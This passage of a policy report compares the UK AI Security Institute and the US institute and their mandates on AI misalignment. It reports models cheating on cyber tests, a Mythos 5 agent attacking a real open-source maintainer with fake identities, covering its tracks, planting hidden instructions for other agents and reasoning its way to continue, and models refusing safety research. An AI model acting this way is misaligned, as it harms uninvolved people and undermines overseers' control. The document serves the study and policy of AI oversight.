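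The institute seems to rely on different people for loss of control than for cyber and crime. In the agenda, it planned to develop cyber scenarios with security agencies and crime scenarios with the Home Office and law enforcement. Its autonomy team relied on regular discussions with the leading developers and other researchers to learn how companies keep their own AI systems under control. This makes sense because GCHQ has no archive of past loss-of-control cases to offer. But it makes the institute especially dependent on the companies for the part of its remit that has no human adversary.

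Some of the practical response now lies outside the institute. Narayan told Parliament that the government had committed £115 million of defence investment to two programmes, one on biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. He was responding to a series of incidents that summer in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended during tests and development, including one at the institute. He thought that following the National Cyber Security Centre's existing advice and monitoring the agents thoroughly would almost certainly have prevented these incidents. That is a fairly strong argument for better containment, but it does not explain why the agents behaved as they did.

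### Access by goodwill

The institute cannot require a company to hand over a model. It relies on the goodwill of the leading developers (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026), and only legislation could change that.

In September 2026, goodwill was not enough to secure the UK AI Security Institute's access to new models. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The institute had usually tested such models before release, but *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold these from the institute until American agencies had finished their own tests. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American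 companies and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The institute regained access after 17 days.

Critics of voluntary access usually warn that a company may stop cooperating when a test threatens to embarrass it. Here the pressure came from another government, and a British statute would only partly protect against that. Parliament could make testing a condition of offering a model in Britain, but the White House could still ask for a delay, and the company would then have to choose which government to comply with.

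MPs made the broader case for legal powers on 18 November. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the institute's work but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework, including no statutory right to see models, no independent checks on companies' safety claims, no compulsory incident reports and no power to halt a deployment.

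For loss of control, the most important of the ten may be the committee's finding that there are too few controls on how companies train, use and contain models internally. Testing before release works well for misuse because criminals mostly cannot use a model until the company releases it. A misaligned model can do damage earlier, while it writes code or runs experiments inside the company that is building it, so the dangerous period may already have begun before the institute receives a copy.

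Dependence also gives the institute a reason to be tactful. If a harsh report could lead to it losing access to the next model, its staff may hesitate over the wording.

Even so, voluntary access has worked. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and note that other national institutes and independent testers use Inspect, its open-source testing software. A company that chooses to cooperate may explain how it built a model and let testers try things that no statute would require, while one compelled by law might send only the minimum.

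Those results are stronger evidence that voluntary access works for misuse than for loss of control. A developer normally wants to hear about a gap in its safeguards, because it can often close the gap and still release the model. If testers found evidence that a model had learned to evade oversight, the developer might have to spend months retraining it or not release it at all. The published successes give little indication of how companies would react to such a finding.

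Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access. They propose research into ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions, which would help an investigator work out who or what took a particular action, such as sending a payroll file. They also want the institute to help build a British industry of companies that test AI systems. They acknowledge that this second role would exceed its present remit as a security research body, so ministers would have to widen the mandate deliberately.

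The government had not committed to legislation by the autumn. In early September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan in a House of Commons letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test. Later that month Narayan (2026) wrote to the chair of the business committee, saying only that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

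### The letter and the guardrails of 30 November 2026

On 29 November 2026 the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a four-page warning about the use of AI to build more capable AI. At his request, the institute published it the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

Much of the evidence came from the companies. Each OpenAI researcher directs almost six eight-hour days of agent work per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year, according to company figures summarised in *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) by ai-monitor, a German commentary site. Anthropic reported that AI models lead 26 per cent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. About 30,000 agents work simultaneously on its internal platform, far more than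 people could watch individually. METR, an independent testing organisation, estimated from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as a result.

The directors also warned that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

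On the same day, the AI Security Institute published a *Technical primer* that defined recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, with no need for human intervention. The primer called the extent and speed of that automation uncertain and said that progress could slow down as well as speed up. It also warned that faster progress could leave too little time to test models and develop safeguards, and that each generation of AI would have more influence over the next as AI did more of the work. People could lose control at that point even if no agent escaped.

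The letter contains good evidence that AI is taking over more research work, but where that leads is much less certain. It also illustrates the institute's position, since officials could warn the Prime Minister about what happens inside AI companies partly because the companies had chosen to disclose it.

Burnham responded at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons select committees question the Prime Minister. His core principle was that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), set out four "guardrails" on which he wants international agreement:

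- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about what they know and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about the risks.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

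The first guardrail describes alignment and control in plain English, and bad actors are not mentioned until the fourth. All the examples in the February 2025 announcement had been about bad actors. Burnham was still concerned about them, and the same day he discussed a recent cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that he believed AI tools had enabled. But the Prime Minister had now explicitly recognised loss of control as a problem in its own right.

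The mandate itself changed rather less. Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, so ministers will have a regular place to discuss the institute's findings. He also tasked the institute with publishing details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and other countries may draw on its expertise.

The guardrails are not yet legally binding. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by the institute, but he did not announce a power to insist on either. The cyber security and resilience bill he promised to pass would make organisations such as energy and water suppliers report serious attacks within 24 hours. That is useful against hackers, but it would not obviously cover an AI developer whose own agent had exceeded its instructions. Nor would the bill give the institute a right to see models, so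 a company could still refuse to show it the next one without breaking British law.

Britain hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when it holds the G20 presidency in 2027. G20 agreements are political commitments rather than binding law. Most major AI developers are based in the United States and China, so the compact would need the support of both governments. In September, the US government asked American companies to withhold their new models from British testers.

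## What alignment research the UK institute has carried out since 2025

The UK institute has published alignment research, although some kinds are much easier to find than others. Many of the posts on UK AISI's blog since 2025 concern cyber attacks, biology and crime, as its new name suggests. But staff have also studied whether agents can copy themselves, break out of confinement or sabotage research, and in July 2026 one of the institute's own cyber tests led to a real case for its alignment researchers to investigate.

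### Tests of what agents could do

In spring 2025 the institute released RepliBench, a set of tests for the abilities an AI system would need to replicate on its own. In March 2026 it added SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of a sandbox.

A month later staff reported a more open-ended experiment. They ran an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on their research platform and took some precautions to keep it from learning about its surroundings. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. An agent that can find out this much can more easily guess when someone is testing it.

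These tests are fairly weak evidence that alignment research continued after the institute was renamed. Criminals could use a model that copies itself from server to server, so a body concerned only with misuse would have reason to run such tests. The tests also measure whether an agent is able to escape, rather than how likely it is to try.

### Sabotage tests before release

The institute's tests for sabotage are better evidence, because they look for harm that no human has asked for. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, from November 2025, describes tests of three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and was given safety work that would adjust the behaviour or autonomy of future models. The testers watched for sabotage, such as a subtle bug in an oversight tool or poisoned training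 data.

The earlier study found no sabotage, and *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), which extended the work to four models, again found none. However, the early version of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to do the safety research. They objected to its direction or scope, or to taking part in their own training. An open refusal is much less dangerous than sabotage because staff can see it, but it would be a nuisance for a company that relied on these models for safety work.

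A test that finds no misbehaviour is weak evidence if the models knew they were being watched, so the team put much of its effort into making the tests realistic. It built on Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one AI model simulates a setting for another. The team ran real coding tasks from the institute's own use of Claude through the simulation, and the models could not reliably tell the simulated versions from the original records. When asked, though, the models could still distinguish alignment tests from ordinary work, because the tasks themselves revealed which were tests. The team also acknowledged that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempted sabotage only when confident of success.

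### Theory

Theoretical alignment researchers look for general arguments, often mathematical ones, that a training method would keep a system reliable even where people cannot check its work. Before joining the institute as its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving helped develop debate, one of the best-known proposals. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, in the hope that a person can judge the argument even when the question is too hard to answer directly.

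The institute's blog includes little of this kind of work, and its entries since 2025 are mostly about experiments, software and partnerships. The closest example is its work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In 2024 the institute planned to sketch safety cases for systems more advanced than any that existed then, focusing on loss of control. It also supports alignment research outside government, and announced grants for 60 projects in February 2026.

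### The July 2026 incident

On 21 July 2026, the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. In the starkest case, staff had accidentally set up a test that was impossible to solve. According to UK AISI, the model tried to get into the institute's evaluation systems by writing and running code on an outside internet service. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

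UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more serious event that began four days later, during an exercise to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts to find a protected piece of data. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems. But staff had deliberately given them access to the open internet, as a human attacker would have, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to see the models' full ability.

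In one run, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, tried to reach its target through a supply-chain attack, by planting malicious code in software the target might use. It picked a real open-source project, unrelated to the test, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a malicious change, and created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

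It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding assistants, to run malicious code. It planted hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them, so a misaligned agent was attempting agent hijacking. In another episode, an agent left public messages on GitHub that offered to work with other agents on the same challenge and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

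The attack failed because the maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who suspected that it was malicious opened it in a secure, isolated environment. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on human vigilance.

The investigators counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most runs went as intended, so the figures are not evidence that such agents attack strangers whenever they can. But the actions came from a handful of connected episodes under unusual conditions, so nobody can estimate from them how often this would happen elsewhere.

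#### What failed in the set-up

The institute noticed the attack on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The activity had started on 25 July, but nobody had been watching the agents as they worked.

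The agents used an internet connection that the institute had allowed, and none broke out of its sandbox. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for earlier, weaker models and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough. Staff had also assumed that alignment training made it unnecessary to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, so nobody did. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge appear impossible to solve unless the agent exceeded its task.

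The faulty instructions may partly explain the agent's behavior, since they made the task impossible while a way around it was available. But the agent behaved the same way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the instructions cannot be the whole explanation.

According to *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), some outside observers thought it obvious that the models should not have had internet access, particularly after OpenAI's agents had been involved in a similar incident at the AI company Hugging Face. The security technologist Bruce Schneier compared the models' behaviour to that of a genie that grants a wish in an unexpected way.

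#### What changed

The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests for about two months. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes three changes the institute made with support from the National Cyber Security Centre. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access, and they restrict where it can go. The institute also monitors each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the test's scope. Finally, it now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its task. After making these changes, the institute resumed most of its testing.

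### Why the model attacked real people

The security review covered how the agent had been able to reach the maintainer, but not why it had chosen to attack them. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", so one possible explanation was that it had mistaken real people for characters in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident. An agent on a long task produces more text than it can process at once, so its software periodically summarises the work so far and the agent continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection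 to the test, and that the agent was on the real internet.

The researchers used each version in two ways. In one, the model resumed its task for up to 50 turns while another AI model simulated realistic responses to its commands, so that nothing reached the internet. In the other, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the scope of the test. They ran the task 225 times per model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification.

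With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 said more often than not, when questioned, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Its behaviour did not change, and even with all 16 clarifications it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Operators would normally put such an order in the agent's instructions rather than in a summary of its own work, and "continuing" the attack included preparing for it. Even so, it is hard to describe the model as simply misinformed when it continued an attack it had usually identified as harmful and out of scope.

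#### Bad reasons for thinking the target was simulated

The researchers also asked each model whether the maintainer was real, and listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model. In 90 per cent of its answers it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project was bait, although many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent it cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a synthetic world, although the date was correct.

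Some of the arguments were circular. Mythos 5 reasoned that the maintainer could not be an uninvolved stranger, because no responsible designer would build a test that required attacking one. This assumes that the attack was part of the test.

Every invalid argument the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the agent to carry on. They called this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 also made more of these mistakes than less capable Anthropic models did, although a more capable model should make fewer. This is a reason not to call the attack an ordinary malfunction.

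Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish a task, but they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained it. Their evidence about the model's reasoning also comes from what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its decisions.

#### Other models

The researchers replayed the incident with six other models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Mythos 5 was the worst case, but all the others except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently continued the attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight at most for the rest.

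A second experiment tested whether the behaviour depended on the details of one incident. Institute researchers had an AI model write 100 different scenarios, each with a difficult cyber challenge, a defined target, and a summary of failed attempts. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results from these scenarios in September 2026. OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 29 per cent of runs, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

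In the ten scenarios that had provoked GPT-6 Astra most in early testing, the model requested permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs. An automated reply always told it to continue and use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated this as approval. Adding a line to the instructions saying that anything not listed was out of scope reduced unsanctioned actions against outsiders from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49.

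Järviniemi and colleagues then used the scenarios to compare eight models, with slightly different figures for those already tested.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
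| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but the last column shows that this was mostly because it identified practical obstacles, such as being unable to set up an account. A more capable model with the same tendencies might overcome them.

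Anthropic's newer models look much better aligned than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility of an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. The institute therefore could not say whether the newer models were better aligned or just better at recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagreed about this.

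In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the responses to its commands were fabricated, so it may have attacked because it knew that nobody could get hurt. The researchers still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Mythos 5 had also described its target as simulated, although the target was a real person.

### Two inquiries into one event

UK AISI kept the security review separate from the alignment investigation. It explained in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that a test environment has to prevent harm even if the model misbehaves, and that the institute also needed to understand how the model's alignment had contributed to the incident.

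A conventional security body would probably have stopped after the first inquiry, once it had closed the internet connection and added monitoring. Those steps would have made the institute's tests much safer, but they would not have helped a company using the same model on its own network. If the institute had instead only studied the model, its next test would still have depended on the model behaving well, which the alignment researchers could not guarantee.

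For the second inquiry, the researchers also needed access that security agencies do not normally have. They had to read the models' full written reasoning and run the models without their cyber filters, which required the developers' cooperation. A few people at the institute and at Anthropic shared the unredacted records, and each organisation published its own analysis. The institute also gave the records to METR for an independent review, which was sensible because both organisations had an interest in the conclusions.

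The alignment findings also matter for the new security measures, because a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can miss an attack if the agent has already wrongly decided that the target is simulated. Anthropic concluded that this would probably have kept its after-the-fact monitor from raising the right alarm in a similar incident of its own. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), an institute report from May, had already warned that AI systems may become harder to monitor.

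## What the US institute's mandate covers and what it leaves out

The US institute's published remit does not require it to investigate a case like that of Mythos 5. Since June 2025 its job has been to measure what AI models can do, look for weaknesses in foreign ones and help American AI spread. In June 2026 President Trump assigned the National Security Agency to decide which models should get early government scrutiny, based only on their hacking ability.

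### The statement of June 2025

The institute's mandate comes from a press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). In it, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", then promised that AI systems would "remain secure to our national security standards". Carvao called this language somewhat contradictory. The six tasks listed below the quotation matter more, because officials can cite them when asking for staff or money.

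The institute's mandate includes writing guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and helping companies develop voluntary standards. An agent that ignores its permissions is arguably not a secure product, so the guideline work gave the institute some basis for its later inquiry into agent security.

The institute is also to sign voluntary agreements with AI developers and lead unclassified tests of "AI capabilities that may pose risks to national security". The department told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Two words in this passage make misalignment hard to include. The first is "capabilities", because a capability test can show that the office agent can use an administrator's password, but not how likely it is to do so unasked.

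The other is "demonstrable", which the department did not define. In June 2025 much of the evidence for misalignment came from staged experiments, and a sceptical official could reasonably have called the danger unproven. That became much harder to argue after the summer of 2026, when agents escaped from tests and attacked real organisations. The institute could therefore take up misalignment without a change in wording, if its superiors agreed.

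The department was more specific about foreign AI. It asked the institute to compare American systems with those of adversaries, to track how widely people adopt foreign AI, and to examine adversaries' systems for security flaws, foreign influence and "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior". Looking for covert behaviour is close to alignment research, because ordinary tests can miss both backdoors and deceptive aims.

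But the department assigned that search only in adversaries' models. The only part of the mandate that might cover an American model that concealed its aims is an introductory sentence about finding "vulnerabilities and threats" in American and foreign systems.

The remaining tasks are to coordinate testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies, and to represent the United States abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The diplomatic task might discourage work on misalignment, since a published finding that a leading American model evades oversight would be useful to a foreign regulator. The words "alignment" and "misalignment" do not appear in the statement, and "safety" appears only in the institute's old name.

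### Priorities in March 2026

Nine months later the institute's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, helped present its work to NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a group of outside advisers. The slides, which NIST (2026) published, give the institute five focus areas:

- supporting the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy
- shaping the international environment to support the adoption of American AI
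- tracking competition between the United States and China over AI
- supporting the secure deployment of American AI
- protecting American AI from adversaries

This list omits cyber, chemical and biological risks, but the slides later include them among the institute's tests. NIST's *Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology (VCAT or Committee) Minutes* (2026) also record them as the institute's focus. The list emphasizes promoting American AI more than the 2025 statement did.

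Misalignment fits best under secure deployment, since a company can hardly deploy an agent securely if the agent may use passwords without permission. In practice, the institute's work on agents was mostly about hijacking. Its staff built a copy of Google's office software, filled it with thousands of realistic files, and measured how easily hidden instructions could take over an agent. With a few changes, they could have used the same copy to see what an agent does when its task is blocked and nobody is attacking it.

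In the slides, "alignment" refers to how well NIST's work matches the president's AI Action Plan and to whether Chinese models follow Communist Party talking points.

One item on the slides concerns misalignment, though it doesn't use the term. The institute had published research on how AI agents try to cheat on standardised tests to get higher scores. No attacker is involved when an agent cheats, and the people running the test did not ask for it. A measurement agency has its own reason to study cheating, because it makes measurements unreliable. But the British institute's troubles in July 2026 also began with the discovery that models were cheating on its cyber tests.

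The institute's staff may know more about misalignment than its focus areas suggest, although outsiders have little way to check. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identified Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment work, as the institute's head of AI safety. Two sources told the publication that the institute was still testing leading models and doing research as it had under President Biden.

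### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, and the government published it in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It has four operative parts, each of which, for a different reason, fails to cover an agent that acts without instructions.

Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the cyber defences of military and civilian government systems. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where officials, AI companies and infrastructure operators would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. A well-defended network is harder for any intruder to enter, including a misaligned agent. But the stated policy is to harden systems against "external threats", and an AI agent deployed in an office is already inside the network. Patching software would not stop it from using a valid password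 it found in a configuration file.

The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Defense Department. NIST, the US institute's parent, is only one of the bodies the three agencies consult when they design the process.

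Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a nerve agent, or one that regularly deceived its operators, would not be covered unless it was also good at breaking into computers. Using cyber ability as a rough guide to danger makes some sense, because a misaligned agent that can hack will do more damage than one that can't. But the benchmark measures what a model can do for whoever is directing it, so it could give similar scores to two models that behaved as differently as Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 did in the British institute's staged runs.

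President Biden's order used a different trigger, the amount of computing power used to train a model. It compelled developers to notify the government before training any model that used a very large amount, and to share their safety test results, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*. Computing power is a crude measure, but using it does not require anyone to guess in advance which danger a model will pose. The firm nevertheless considers Trump's order the broader of the two, and calls it the federal government's most far-reaching venture into the AI market so far.

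Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building would be covered. If so, they can give officials access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners", who would use it to protect critical infrastructure. Developers can also help choose those partners. Giving the government access is voluntary, and the order says this part may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing. However, companies cannot choose whether a model is covered. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objected that the NSA decides this through a classified benchmark "you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

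Officials who have a model for 30 days could test it for anything, including sabotage, but hacking is the only thing the order gives them a reason to test for. The timing also suits tests for misuse better than tests for misalignment, because the company may have been using the model in its own research for months before the 30 days begin. The order does mention insider risk, a term that might have covered the model itself, but only as something officials must guard against while they hold a company's model.

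Trump's order told the Attorney General to give priority to cases against "anyone who utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", including people who use AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose. An employee who orders an agent to copy the payroll database is an obvious target, but staff whose agent borrowed a password are not, because they were using it to install updates. The order created no new offence. Crowell & Moring pointed out that prosecutors had already used the laws it cites, on identity theft, hacking and wire fraud, against this kind of conduct.

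The Congressional Research Service read the order as continuing "an apparent shift in focus" from AI safety, the concern of Biden's order, to AI security. It also said the voluntary system might fail even at catching dangerous hacking tools if major developers declined to take part, officials defined "covered" too narrowly, or the review was too short to find the risks. The shift it describes fits the text of the order well but fits the administration's overall policy less neatly, since three days later Trump signed a memorandum requiring that AI systems adopted for national security be "controllable".

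The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thought similar arrangements might follow for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive risks. These all involve people with hostile aims, so a much wider version of the order could still miss an AI agent that acts without instructions. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank, called the focus on cyber capabilities understandable, but noted that the order did not explain which factors would decide whether a model was covered.

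### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The administration acted far more forcefully in the same month, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and the company had to take them offline. The risk was again hacking. The Congressional Research Service described the case as the suspension of a model "showing advanced cyber capabilities" and suggested that Congress consider how such action might affect companies' willingness to cooperate with the voluntary system.

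The institute had little influence on the outcome. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested the model days before the government blocked it, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. The outcome depended more on a struggle for influence over the president among the White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

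Mythos 5's attack during the British test came a month later. Reviewers who had looked only at the model's hacking ability would have known that it could carry out such an attack, but not how likely it was to do so.

### The halt to published evaluations

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* linked the instruction to a dispute inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. The pause applied to reports on particular models, which may be why the institute could still work on guidance and publish a draft on evaluation methods in November.

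Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help attackers. The reason for withholding findings on whether a model sabotages its operator's work is less clear. The British institute published such findings while withholding records that could have exposed people or methods. The public would not know if American testers have run similar experiments since June 2026.

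Republican Senator Ted Budd objected before the end of the month. In a letter to Kratsios and Cairncross, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), he argued that open findings help later researchers and that the institute's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. He supported the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together. Even in defending the institute, he listed only dangers from adversaries: the theft of American technology, malicious prompt injections and data poisoning by foreign states.

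### Directors and the White House

The institute had three heads in four months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a well-regarded researcher who had worked at Anthropic, and the White House removed him after four days. Transformer attributed the removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Fall took over and presented the institute as a scientific body. "Independent, rigorous measurement science is essential to understanding frontier AI," he said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

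Fall left in July. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary and expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took charge in the meantime. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that Fall's departure left the institute without a permanent leader while Washington was rethinking how to oversee the most advanced models. The institute still had no permanent leader in November.

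White House influence over the institute began well before the plan to move three of its officials there. Reuters, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage it about six months earlier, which would be around the time of Burns's removal. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the White House had recently asked institute officials to report informally to one of its offices.

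Critics of this arrangement fear that officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. Informal reporting is a poor way to get those benefits, though, because a staff member asked by telephone to change a report has no written rule to cite in refusing. Misalignment findings seem especially vulnerable to this pressure because they reflect badly on the American company that built the model, while a report on a Chinese model's weaknesses embarrasses a rival.

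The renaming order of 29 September did not settle these questions. It gave the institute a longer name but no new task. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). NIST has been changing its web pages to match, and one of its laboratories now applies the term to an agent that helps fill in a database of software flaws.

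### Whether the remit was too narrow

The case for the 2025 remit is that it covers what a small measurement agency can do well. Testers can build a simulated network and measure how far a model gets in attacking it, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Methods for testing misalignment are much less settled, and even the British institute was unsure what its results for Anthropic's newest models meant. The US institute has far less money, so it might reasonably leave this testing to others until the methods improve.

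Another argument for the narrow remit is that a focus on hackers, weapons and China was probably easier for this administration to support than a remit inherited from Biden's safety policy, and a narrower institute was better than none. Axios reported that people expected the institute to turn from safety to speeding up AI development at the start of Trump's term. It kept testing instead, and by May 2026 it had done more than 40 evaluations, according to ExecutiveGov, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied those models with their safeguards reduced or removed, which shows a trust the institute could easily have lost.

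The case against the mandate is that the government ended up measuring what was easy to measure. By the summer of 2026, when agents from American companies began breaking out of their tests, it had a classified benchmark for hacking under way, but no comparable programme was publicly known for finding out which models were likely to break out. The three agencies that wrote the October guidance on control incidents were responding to events that had already happened. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations had called the June order a good start that needed more robust policy behind it. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) was harsher, arguing that cuts to agencies and contradictory impulses about regulation had undermined trust in the administration's ability to oversee AI.

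The US institute's remit only partly explains its limited influence. Transformer found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's published safety documents for Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American one with none. Finding vulnerabilities is within the American institute's remit, so money, staff and standing must account for much of the difference. No company or federal agency has a legal duty to act on the US institute's findings, and adding misalignment to its list of risks would not have changed that.

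Because of its broader remit, the British institute employed people who could replay the attack on the software project and work out why the model had carried on. The remit did not prevent the attack, which resulted from the institute's own test. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models took part, are both American companies that have testing agreements with the US institute. The US institute could therefore have run the same kind of investigation without new access to models. It would only have had to decide that an uninstructed attack was as demonstrable a risk as an instructed one.

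## US government tests of Chinese AI models

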